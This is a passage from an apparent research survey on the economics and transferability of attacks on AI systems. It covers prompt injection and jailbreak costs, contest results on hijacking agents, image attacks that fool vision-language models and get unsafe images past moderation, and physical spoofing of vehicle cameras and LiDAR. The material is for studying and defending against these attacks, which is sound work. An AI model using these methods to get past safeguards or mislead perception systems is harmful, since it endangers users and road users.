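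An attacker who puts commands on a public web page pays the same amount however many agents read it. In Khodayari and colleagues' test on real web pages, models followed 1.6% of the commands. At that rate, if a page cost $20 a year to run and agents read it 6,300 times, it would produce about 100 successes at 20 cents each. If agents read it only 63 times, the one expected success would cost $20. The attacker has little control over how often agents read the page.

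Better-trained models make attacks more expensive because fewer attempts succeed. The success rate of commands injected by OpenAI's automated attacker fell from 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on GPT-6 Astra, which makes each success about 18 times as expensive if nothing else changes. Although this is a large improvement, a success that cost 20 cents would still cost only about $3.60.

Contest prizes are a poor guide to the cost of getting an agent to read injected commands, because the organisers of the large public contests arrange this for the competitors.

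### Equipment and presence at the scene

The equipment for sensor spoofing and physical perturbation can also be cheap. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect a LiDAR's own pulses, creating a false obstacle or hiding a real one. The mirrors cost about $60 in total and needed no electronics.

The research cost much more, since Yahia and colleagues had a test vehicle with a commercial LiDAR and a full set of driving software. Someone who copies the method doesn't need the vehicle or the software, but still has to know the road and work out an angle for each site. The attacker's only feedback is whether the vehicle visibly brakes or swerves.

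| Method | Equipment | Skill | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Usually a few dollars for printing | Machine learning to compute the pattern, none to attach it | A short visit beforehand |
| Mirror | About $60 | Some geometry and knowledge of the route | A visit beforehand |
| Laser | A purpose-built device, generally the most specialised of the four | Optics, electronics and knowledge of the sensor | A device in view of the sensor as the vehicle passes |
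| Radio transmitter | Often a few hundred dollars for a general-purpose device | Signal processing | A device within radio range throughout the attack |

A laser attack can take a lot of preparation even when the attacker already has the device. The attack in *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make a vehicle misjudge its own position. The attacker first travels the victim's route to record LiDAR data, then uses the recording to choose where a false signal would do most damage. The choice of location matters because Nagata and colleagues consider it impractical to use several devices. They assume that the victim follows a fixed route, as an autonomous bus does, and that the attacker can identify its sensor from its appearance or from documents. The attacker can reuse the device on another bus line, but has to survey the new route.

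Whether the attacker has to be present also affects the risk of getting caught. Someone who leaves a mirror or a patch can be gone before the vehicle arrives, but the object remains as evidence and passers-by may notice it. A laser needs a clear line of sight to the sensor, which limits where the attacker can hide it. A radio transmitter can be hidden, but anyone with direction-finding equipment can trace it while it is on.

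A jailbreaker mainly risks losing their account. If an account looks dangerous, OpenAI may review it, make the model refuse more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole company. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids these measures.

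### Which costs recur and how long an attack lasts

| Attack | Cost that falls with repetition | Cost for each new victim or use | What ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Finding the wording | A query and some risk to the account | A change to the model or its filters |
| Injected command on a public page | Writing and placing the text | Almost nothing | A change to the model, or removal of the page |
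| Injected command in a private message | Writing the text | Research on the victim and delivery | A change to the model or the mail filter |
| Printed patch | Computing the pattern | Printing and a visit | A new perception model, or removal of the patch |
| Mirror | Learning the method | Mirrors, a visit and an angle for the site | Checks against other sensors, or removal of the mirror |
| Laser or radio transmitter | Equipment and training | Travel, a device on site and often a survey | Changes to the sensor, or checks against others |

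A vendor that runs its own model can end an attack quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to attack ChatGPT Agent, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. An attacker who had spent weeks finding the same flaws could have lost all that work overnight, but only after OpenAI learned of them.

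A patch often blocks a jailbreak's wording but not the idea behind it. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before testing them because they expected providers to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. The rewritten versions often worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose a vendor blocks the jailbreak in the invented example after 100 uses, and rewording it costs $500 instead of another $6,000. Each success in the next hundred uses then costs about $7, compared with $76 in the first hundred.

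New versions of a model don't always remove old weaknesses. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they included about as many or more on the newer model. When OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, however, none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a working exploit that met the company's criteria.

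Attackers can make a jailbreak last longer by keeping it secret. Publishing it lets more people benefit from the same development work, but also brings the patch sooner. This trade-off disappears with open-weight models, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

Physical attacks probably last longer than attacks on hosted models. A mirror can fool a LiDAR because of the way light reflects, so no new wording or filter will stop the attack. A manufacturer can update the software to compare the LiDAR's readings with a camera's, but it has to check that the change doesn't make the vehicle ignore real obstacles. If the fix needs a new sensor, someone has to install it in every vehicle.

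## Whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who can't inspect a model can prepare an attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Reported success rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the kind of attack, what the attacker wants the model to do, and how well the attacker avoids fitting the attack too closely to one model.

### Transfer, universality and shared weaknesses

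An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the surrogate, which is the model the attacker prepared it on. The transfer rate is the share of attacks that transfer. Some researchers calculate it over all the attacks they prepared, while others include only those that worked on the surrogate, which usually gives a higher rate.

A universal attack works across many inputs or requests to the same model, which is different from transferring to other models. One string might get a hundred harmful requests past a model's refusals and still fail on every other model. A perturbation computed for one photograph might fool ten classifiers but do nothing when added to another photograph.

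Models can also share a weakness without any transfer. Suppose someone writes a plain order on a web page, without preparing it on any model, and five models obey it because they all tend to follow orders in the text they read. The distinction matters when a developer decides what to fix. If an attack depends on a surrogate, making the model less like those that anyone can download may help. This would do little about a weakness that models have because they all learned to follow instructions.

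To tell transfer from a shared weakness, researchers need to know how often similar attacks prepared without a surrogate succeed on the target. For a computed perturbation, the comparison is random noise of the same size. For a jailbreak string, it is the plain request, alone or followed by random characters. Published transfer rates often lack such a comparison.

### Any error or a chosen one

An attacker who wants a classifier with 1,000 labels to make a mistake succeeds if it outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, whereas one who wants it to label a stop sign as a particular speed-limit sign needs that exact label.

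Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared about a hundred published attack methods on 1,000 pictures. In most tests they used one surrogate classifier, ResNet-50, to alter the pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They then tested the altered pictures on seven other ordinary classifiers and five defended ones.

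The simplest iterative attack, which takes ten gradient steps, fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the pictures and the seven other ordinary classifiers on an average of 20%. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 on 49% and the others on 29%. The ten-step attack transferred less well, apparently because repeated steps exploit details peculiar to the surrogate.

Newer methods are designed to prevent this by computing the gradient on many altered versions of the picture, which favours changes that work on all of them. Five of these methods appear in both sets of tests, and their average success on the seven other classifiers was as follows.

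| Method | What it varies | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | The picture and the surrogate, at random | 96% | 24% |
| L2T | The picture, with a learned mix of changes | 85% | 78% |
| BSR | The order and angle of blocks in the picture | 84% | 27% |
| DeCoWA | The picture's shape, by warping it | 82% | 26% |
| STM | The picture's style | 79% | 15% |

These averages leave out ResNet-50 itself. The averages that Wang and colleagues print include it, along with the defended classifiers.

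With most methods, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label transferred much less often than attacks aimed at any error, even though the chosen-label attacks had 300 steps and the others only ten. L2T was a clear exception. A likely reason for the gap is that different classifiers have roughly similar boundaries for a class such as "dog" but differ in which wrong label lies just beyond them.

Using more surrogates helped cause errors in general, but not produce a chosen label. Preparing pictures on four convolutional networks at once raised the rate of any error on four vision transformers, which process images differently, from 23% to 54%. The same simple approach produced the chosen label 0.6% of the time.

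The results for defended classifiers show why the error rate without an attack matters. A classifier trained to resist perturbations mislabeled 38% to 50% of pictures under nearly every method, including the weakest. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, so much of this is probably the classifier's ordinary error rate. When they counted only attacks that produced a chosen label, nearly every method succeeded less than 1% of the time on the same classifier, though OPS reached 45%.

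Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did worse than older ones that had been left out of the original comparisons. They recommend saving altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them, because some studies use pixel values that these files can't store.

### Text jailbreaks

GCG, the gradient attack on text, became well known in 2023 partly because its strings transferred between models. Andy Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and used them to jailbreak closed models from several companies. The suffixes were also universal, meaning each worked on many requests. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that suffixes optimised on the open model Vicuna increased answers that were both harmful and helpful by around 24% when tried on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

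But in 2024 Nicholas Meade and colleagues tested such suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently.

More recently, Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on a surrogate and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests. Success levelled off after the first few steps, which suggests that more searching on the surrogate would not have helped much, though the search again had only ten steps.

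Ehghaghi and colleagues name the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO in their plan but as Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older and much smaller relative of the target, in their results. If it was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack worked on nearly every request to the surrogate but far less often on the target, even though both models come from the same developer. The 15% success rate would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which Qwen3-8B answers the same requests with no suffix.

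Jailbreaks in ordinary language can transfer better, but their success depends heavily on the target model. Prompts written by Gautam and colleagues' agent usually worked on GPT-4.1-mini but hardly ever on GPT-5.2. An average transfer rate is therefore a poor predictor of success on any one model.

### Injected commands in two public contests

The largest public test of injected commands on several models is a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

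To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model.

The set also includes attacks first found on the model being tested, which matters most for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% rate is about 67 successes. Of the attacks in the set, 44 were first found on it, and at least half of those worked again when repeated. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

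How well an attack carried over depended strongly on which model it had first beaten.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that some attacks are just stronger than others. An attack that beats the hardest target would then usually beat easier ones too, whatever weakness each model has. The scenarios may also contribute, because contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 in the main results, and those 13 may have been the easiest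 to attack on every model.

It is also unclear how much of this is transfer in the strict sense. The contest recorded which model an attack beat, but contestants could switch between models and reuse attacks that had worked, so an attack that beat a strong model may have been developed on a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this reuse may inflate the apparent transfer.

In the most widely successful attack, one contestant submitted 63 nearly identical commands that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together, the commands worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is strong evidence that many models share a weakness, but it doesn't show that preparing the command on any one model helped it work on the others.

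An earlier contest produced similar but less detailed evidence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) collected 4,700 successful attacks across 44 scenarios and ran them on 19 models, some of which, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario after 10 to 100 attacks. The set has about 107 attacks per scenario, so 100 attempts use almost all the attacks available for one scenario. The result shows that an attacker with a large collection will probably find an attack that works on a new model, but not that a typical attack transfers.

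### Image jailbreaks

Pictures optimised to make a vision-language model drop its refusals have transferred much less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised such pictures on open models. The pictures reliably jailbroke those models but had little or no effect on others, even when optimised on eight models at once. Using the same image encoder in the surrogate and the target made no clear difference. The exceptions were models that were near-copies of each other, such as two stages in the training of one model. Javier Rando and colleagues also failed to find transfer in a study that year, using models of a different design.

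Transfer is different for images that contain readable text. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) generated combinations of images and text on open models, then tested 1,100 from each of five methods on closed models. Two of the methods, BAP and IDEATOR, mostly rely on the picture and prompt together, while the other three put the harmful request into the image as text.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
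|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 49% | 8% | 39% | 38% |
| IDEATOR | 38% | 9% | 26% | 53% |
| MML (disguised text) | 85% | 56% | 15% | 43% |
| Flowcharts | 71% | 71% | 67% | 37% |
| CSDJ (text among distracting images) | 83% | 78% | 78% | 66% |

Gallivanone and colleagues treat this as evidence that attacks transfer from open to closed models. For the methods that use text, the models seem instead to share a weakness, because the target only has to read the words and treat them less strictly than it would treat the same words in a prompt. An attacker could have drawn many of these flowcharts without a surrogate model.

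An attack can also become much less effective between versions of a model. MML worked 56% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 3% on Opus 4.7 and 15% on Opus 4.8. These percentages come from one automated judge, and Gallivanone and colleagues advise reading them as comparisons rather than absolute rates. They also generated more attacks on the open models whose attacks had transferred best in early tests, so the collection over-represents attacks that transfer.

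### Misleading images

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for computed changes to images, using a method called O-Attack. The attacker picks a source picture and a target picture, such as one of a street market. The method changes the source so slightly that people still see the original, but vision-language models describe something close to the target.

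The surrogates are three open versions of CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. O-Attack adjusts the source picture until the encoders represent it much like the target picture and its captions. Earlier methods compared only each encoder's final output, but O-Attack also uses several layers just before it. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders as it works, and penalises changes that suit one surrogate much better than another. The search sends no queries to the target models, although a GPT model writes the captions beforehand.

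With pixel changes limited to 16/255, O-Attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of pictures across ten frontier models. It succeeded on 77% for GPT-5.4, 82% for Claude 4.6 and 81% for Gemini 3.1, and the lowest rate was 62%, for MiMo V2.5. An older method using the same three surrogate models averaged 36%. In tests on six of the ten models, O-Attack's success rate fell from 81% at 16/255 to 67% at 12/255 and 48% at 8/255.

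The target model described both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5. This test is looser than requiring one exact label, but chance resemblance explains very little of the result, since the weakest rival method succeeded 0.6% of the time on average.

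The altered pictures also misled models in other tasks. Across six models, average accuracy on questions about the original pictures fell from 61% to 16%. In a content-moderation test, O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected by GPT-5.5 from 76% to 9%, and by Claude Opus 4.8 from 66% to 1%. Letting a model reason for longer gave no reliable protection. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a lot of reasoning.

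### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

Computed images can mislead many models about what a picture shows, but researchers have had little success making one that stops several models from refusing requests. Gupta and colleagues, writing before O-Attack, tried to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer even though text jailbreaks and perturbations that fool classifiers often do. They distinguish attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts the input into.

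Their derivation starts with a simple network that converts an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and then takes a weighted sum, with weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network computes exactly the same outputs but stores its representation in different coordinates. A matrix $Q$ relates the two:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input. In the second network, $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel:

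$$\tilde{f}(x+\delta) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

The attack has the same effect on both networks. Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network gives

$$\tilde{w}\cdot(\tilde{\phi}(x)+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

so its output changes by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The two changes match only if $Q$ happens to leave the relevant direction alone.

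For a change of limited length, the strongest attack on the first network points in the same direction as $w$. Gupta and colleagues then assume that $Q$ is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. If a representation had only two numbers and the rotation were 90 degrees, $R$ would be 0 and the attack would do nothing. At 180 degrees $R$ would be −1, and the attack would push the output the wrong way.

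Real representations have thousands of numbers, and two random directions in such a large space are almost always close to perpendicular. The average of $R$ is exactly zero, because the attack is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

for a representation of $H$ numbers. With 4,096 numbers, a common size for language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this gives $\sqrt{2/(3.14\times 4{,}096)} \approx 0.012$. The attack typically has about 1.2% of its original effect. According to a bound that Gupta and colleagues give, the chance that it keeps even 10% is below three in a billion.

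The algebra is correct, but much of the result follows directly from the assumptions. Attacks on the input transfer perfectly because the two networks, by definition, give the same output for every input, including altered ones. Real models that agree on ordinary inputs often disagree on altered ones, as the 20% average for plain gradient search shows. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation.

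### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that the researchers had not used to prepare them. Changes added to an internal layer worked on the classifier used to prepare them but mostly failed on the others, though they had some success at the earliest layer. This is an easy case for transfer because the classifiers had the same design and training pictures.

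For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a set of optimised lists of numbers, inserted where the representations of words would normally go, so a user couldn't type one. The researchers used 80 lists in each prompt. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on an unrelated model, even if its representations had the same length. But the attack was unreliable even on the model used to develop it, which the researchers say limits their conclusions.

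They then made 13 closely related models by training one Llama model further on three sets of data and saving versions at different points. Soft prompts often transferred among these models. On a scale where 1 means two representations point the same way, the related models scored above 0.9 and the unrelated ones below 0.05. This fits the derivation well, since further training had barely rotated the representation.

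The tests on vision-language models used 16 open models of similar construction. The researchers optimised text suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14, without any image. Some suffixes succeeded on up to 100% of requests on a new model, but the success rate of a single suffix could range from 0% to 100% across models. Suffixes transferred somewhat better between models that contained the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

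To explain why image jailbreaks often fail to transfer, Gupta and colleagues looked at the projector, the part of a vision-language model that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. After this step, no two models represented the same pictures in a similar way. When they skipped the image encoder and projector and directly optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the jailbreaks did transfer. They conclude that projectors differ enough between models to prevent image jailbreaks from transferring.

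The models in Rando and colleagues' 2024 study do not fit this explanation well. They process images and text together from the start, with no separate projector of this kind, yet image jailbreaks still failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images too differently for the jailbreaks to transfer, but they did not test that.

### What O-Attack means for this account

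In its simplest form, the account is that a vision-language model processes text as its input and an image more like a change to its internal representation. If so, image attacks should transfer only between models whose representations line up. Nie and colleagues changed only images, and their attack worked on 24 models. Either the frontier models' representations line up better than those of the small open models, or the account has to distinguish between kinds of image attack.

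Whether an attack transfers depends partly on the attacker's goal. O-Attack makes the image encoder represent a street as a market, and the rest of the model can then work normally. This relies mainly on what models have in common, because each model's projector, though different, has learned to pass on "market" correctly. Removing a refusal depends more on the parts that differ, because the image has to push the language model into unusual behaviour through a projector the attacker never saw.

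The moderation test fits this explanation. O-Attack got unsafe images past GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because the models described violent pictures as harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall, and judged those scenes safe. An attack can defeat a safeguard on many models if a false description is enough to get past it.

Attacks may also transfer because models share image encoders. Many open vision-language models contain CLIP or a close relative, so an attack prepared on CLIP may target nearly the same component in those models. O-Attack's highest success rate, 95.5%, was on LLaVA v1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder. Success rates were generally lower on the frontier models, whose makers mostly do not disclose their encoders.

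Nie and colleagues measured how similar their surrogates were to the image encoders of two open models, LLaVA v1.6 and InternVL 3.5. In some cases, layers just before the last matched better than the last ones, which is why O-Attack uses them. These measurements are not direct evidence about GPT-5.4 or Claude 4.6. The similarity score they used, centered kernel alignment (CKA), ignores rotations, so a high score shows that two models group pictures in similar ways, but not that their coordinates line up. Two networks that differed only by the random rotation in Gupta and colleagues' derivation would get a perfect score, but an attack on the representation would keep only about 1.2% of its effect.

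O-Attack may only need the models to group pictures in similar ways, because it changes the pixels and each target then runs its own encoder on them. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, it would be an attack on the input, and the models would share a way of relating pictures to meanings.

The attacker's goal seems to matter more than whether the models share an encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, so a shared encoder is not enough to make every image attack transfer. It may still be why images that cause false descriptions transfer as often as they do. To test this, researchers could prepare both kinds of image on the same surrogates, with the same pixel limit, and try them on targets with related and unrelated encoders. If false descriptions still transferred to unrelated encoders and jailbreaks still failed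 on related ones, the goal would be the main cause of the difference.

The attacks also differ in quality. O-Attack more than doubled the success of an older method that used the same surrogates, and on classifiers the gap between plain and refined methods was even larger. The failures of 2024 show only that the methods of that time did not produce transferable image jailbreaks, not that none exist.

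### Other explanations

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models trained on similar pictures learn the same "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people and are easy to disturb. An attack that adds such a pattern should work on any model that has learned it. In one experiment, they trained a new classifier only on perturbed pictures, each labelled with the wrong answer that the perturbation was meant to cause. The classifier still recognised many ordinary pictures correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the labels.

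This explains much of the same evidence without distinguishing inputs from representations. Pictures of markets share patterns that many models learn, which would help O-Attack transfer. Ordinary training pictures probably contain no patterns that mean "stop refusing", so an image jailbreak has to exploit something more specific to one model. Nie and colleagues also found that O-Attack's changes, when amplified, showed clearer outlines of the target objects than the changes made by several older methods. Some of what transfers may therefore be visible features at very low contrast rather than patterns that people cannot recognise.

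Wang and colleagues emphasise overfitting instead. A long gradient search can end at a change that works only for the surrogate's exact weights. Some of the best methods look for a change that keeps working when they slightly alter the picture or the surrogate, and such a change is more likely to work on other models. This explains very well how to improve transfer, but not why separate models have the same weaknesses.

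The explanations lead to different expectations about future models. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If this means that their coordinates line up, image jailbreaks and other attacks on representations should start to transfer. If it means only that they group things in more similar ways, false descriptions should transfer even better, but there would be less reason to expect the same of dropped refusals.

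## Perturbations and false sensor signals in the physical world

The models in these transfer tests received images as files, but an attacker at the roadside can't upload a file to a passing vehicle. The attack has to enter through a camera or LiDAR and remain effective through all the processing the vehicle's software does before the vehicle brakes or turns.

### Four grades of evidence

Researchers use "physical" and "real-world" for very different tests, so it helps to separate four grades of evidence:

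- In a simulation, researchers alter recorded sensor data or run a virtual vehicle.
- In a component test, a printed pattern, an object or a transmitted signal reaches a real sensor, and researchers check what the sensor or one perception model outputs.
- In a system test, the attack reaches a complete vehicle in a closed area, and the vehicle's own software decides how to respond.
- In a product test, the attack reaches a commercial product that customers use, with its ordinary software.

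An experiment with a higher grade is closer to a real attack but isn't always better. A simulation can cover thousands of cases, while a test on a real car may have three runs. Many papers mix grades. If researchers measure a laser's effect on a real sensor and then feed the measurements to a virtual vehicle, any crash is still a simulation result.

### Optimising a pattern for many views

An attacker who perturbs a digital picture knows exactly which pixel each change will affect, but distance, angle and light alter how a printed perturbation appears to a camera. For example, to a camera with 30 pixels per degree, a stop sign 75 cm wide is about 130 pixels wide from 10 metres away, but only about 26 from 50 metres. At 50 metres each pixel blends the colours of nearly 3 cm of sign, so finer details disappear. From the side, the sign looks narrower and each pixel covers a different part of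 it. Sunlight, shade and printer ink can easily change the colours by more than the 8 steps out of 255 that a digital attack may allow.

In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by optimising over a range of viewing conditions instead of a single picture. They called the method expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

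As in the digital attack, $x$ is the picture of the sign, $\delta$ the pattern, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The new element $t$ is one way the sign might look to the camera, for example from 30 metres away, slightly from the left and in shade. $T$ is the full range of conditions the attacker expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that range. The attacker can't calculate this average exactly, so at each step they draw $n$ random conditions and follow the gradient of

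$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, t_i(x+\delta),\, y)$$

A detail that works at only one distance adds little to the average across views, so the search favours shapes and colours that work from many views. These are usually bold enough for people to see.

The method has two weak points. The attacker has to guess the range of conditions, and a wet sign or an unfamiliar camera may fall outside it. The method also maximises average success across those conditions. A pattern that works in nine views out of ten scores very well, but an approaching car's camera captures the sign many times, and the one view in which the pattern fails may be enough for the car's model to recognise the sign.

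### Stop signs from 2017 to 2024

Stop signs became a standard target for physical perturbations. In the best-known early work, published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers soon extended the method, RP2 (robust physical perturbations), to object detectors, which have to locate the sign as well as classify it.

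*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or posters to hide a sign from a detector or create a false one. Three of them hid signs from models that the attackers had not used to prepare the pattern.

| Attack | Reported success on the model used to prepare it | Reported success on another model |
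|---|---|---|
| RP2, 2018 | 63.5% | 18.9% |
| SIB, 2019 | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| FTE, 2022 | 98.8% | 89.8% |

These figures come from component tests on academic detectors, and tests on commercial products were rare. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical perturbation attack on a commercial recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the system's internal model. The FTE researchers later fooled one unnamed car model, and a 2024 study tested false signs on one Tesla model.

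### Tests on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from popular brands in the US. They computed patterns on two open detectors, which served as surrogates for the cars' own systems, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Each car approached from about 50 metres at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon sun. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. They tested each pairing with three attack methods and both surrogates, for a total of 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

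In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two combinations, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had worked on a commercial car in its own paper, failed on all four cars.

Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. But the 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs, which is good evidence that these patterns rarely work on these cars. Although Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks, poor copies probably don't explain the failures, because the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the surrogate models. Still, one of the two successes used RP2, which had transferred less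 than 20% of the time in the original paper, and it worked every time on a car people can buy.

The cars ran their ordinary software, so this was a product test, but driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop is far from normal driving. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

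To find out why the attacks failed, the researchers showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, because their software stored the sign's type and location until they passed that point.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. An attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment, it succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If a false sign has only a 10% chance of being detected at each moment, it succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account,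 some attacks with earlier success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model.

The memory can't explain every failed attack, though. The car that the two attacks fooled has a memory for stop signs, and the only car without one resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' detectors and the open surrogates probably matter at least as much.

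### From a false return to a false object

The timing trick that Petit and colleagues used to copy their wall adds false points to a LiDAR's scan, but a few points don't make an obstacle. In Baidu's Apollo driving software, as it was in 2019, the points went through five steps:

1. The software used a map to discard points outside the road.
2. It sorted the remaining points within 60 metres into a grid and summarised each cell, for example by the number and height of its points.
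3. A neural network estimated the probability that each cell was part of an obstacle.
4. The software grouped likely cells into clusters and drew a box around each cluster that passed a further check.
5. A tracker linked the boxes from one scan to the next and worked out each object's speed.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) reproduced a known spoofing attack on a real sensor by blindly replaying laser pulses. They tried various patterns, including a false wall, but the Apollo driving software detected no obstacle on the road. One likely reason is that the laser could affect only about 8 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view, too little for an object about 5 metres ahead.

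They then measured which points the laser could control and used optimisation to choose points that the neural network would detect as an obstacle. A plain search succeeded 30% of the time, and combining it with samples from a wider range of positions raised this to about 75%. The attacker had full access to Apollo's model. The work on the sensor was a component test, while the driving results came from Apollo's simulator, where the false obstacle made a moving vehicle brake hard and kept another from leaving a traffic light.

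The optimised attack needed only about 60 points, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced this to how detectors handle hidden objects. Detectors learn to recognise a car partly hidden behind another from the few points it returns, but they don't check whether anything is blocking the view. Sun and colleagues imitated the sparse outlines of partly hidden cars and placed them in the open, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. This fooled three detectors about 80% of the time without knowledge of the models.

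The optimised attack transferred much less well. Sun and colleagues made 20 patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none fooled the other two detectors. Blind replay worked on that later version, so its failure in 2019 does not generalise. The 80% figure comes from simulation. The researchers used a real sensor to measure how many points they could inject, but they inserted the false cars into recorded scenes. A check for sparse objects with nothing in front of them reduced the success rate to 5.5%.

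### High speed, long range and newer sensors

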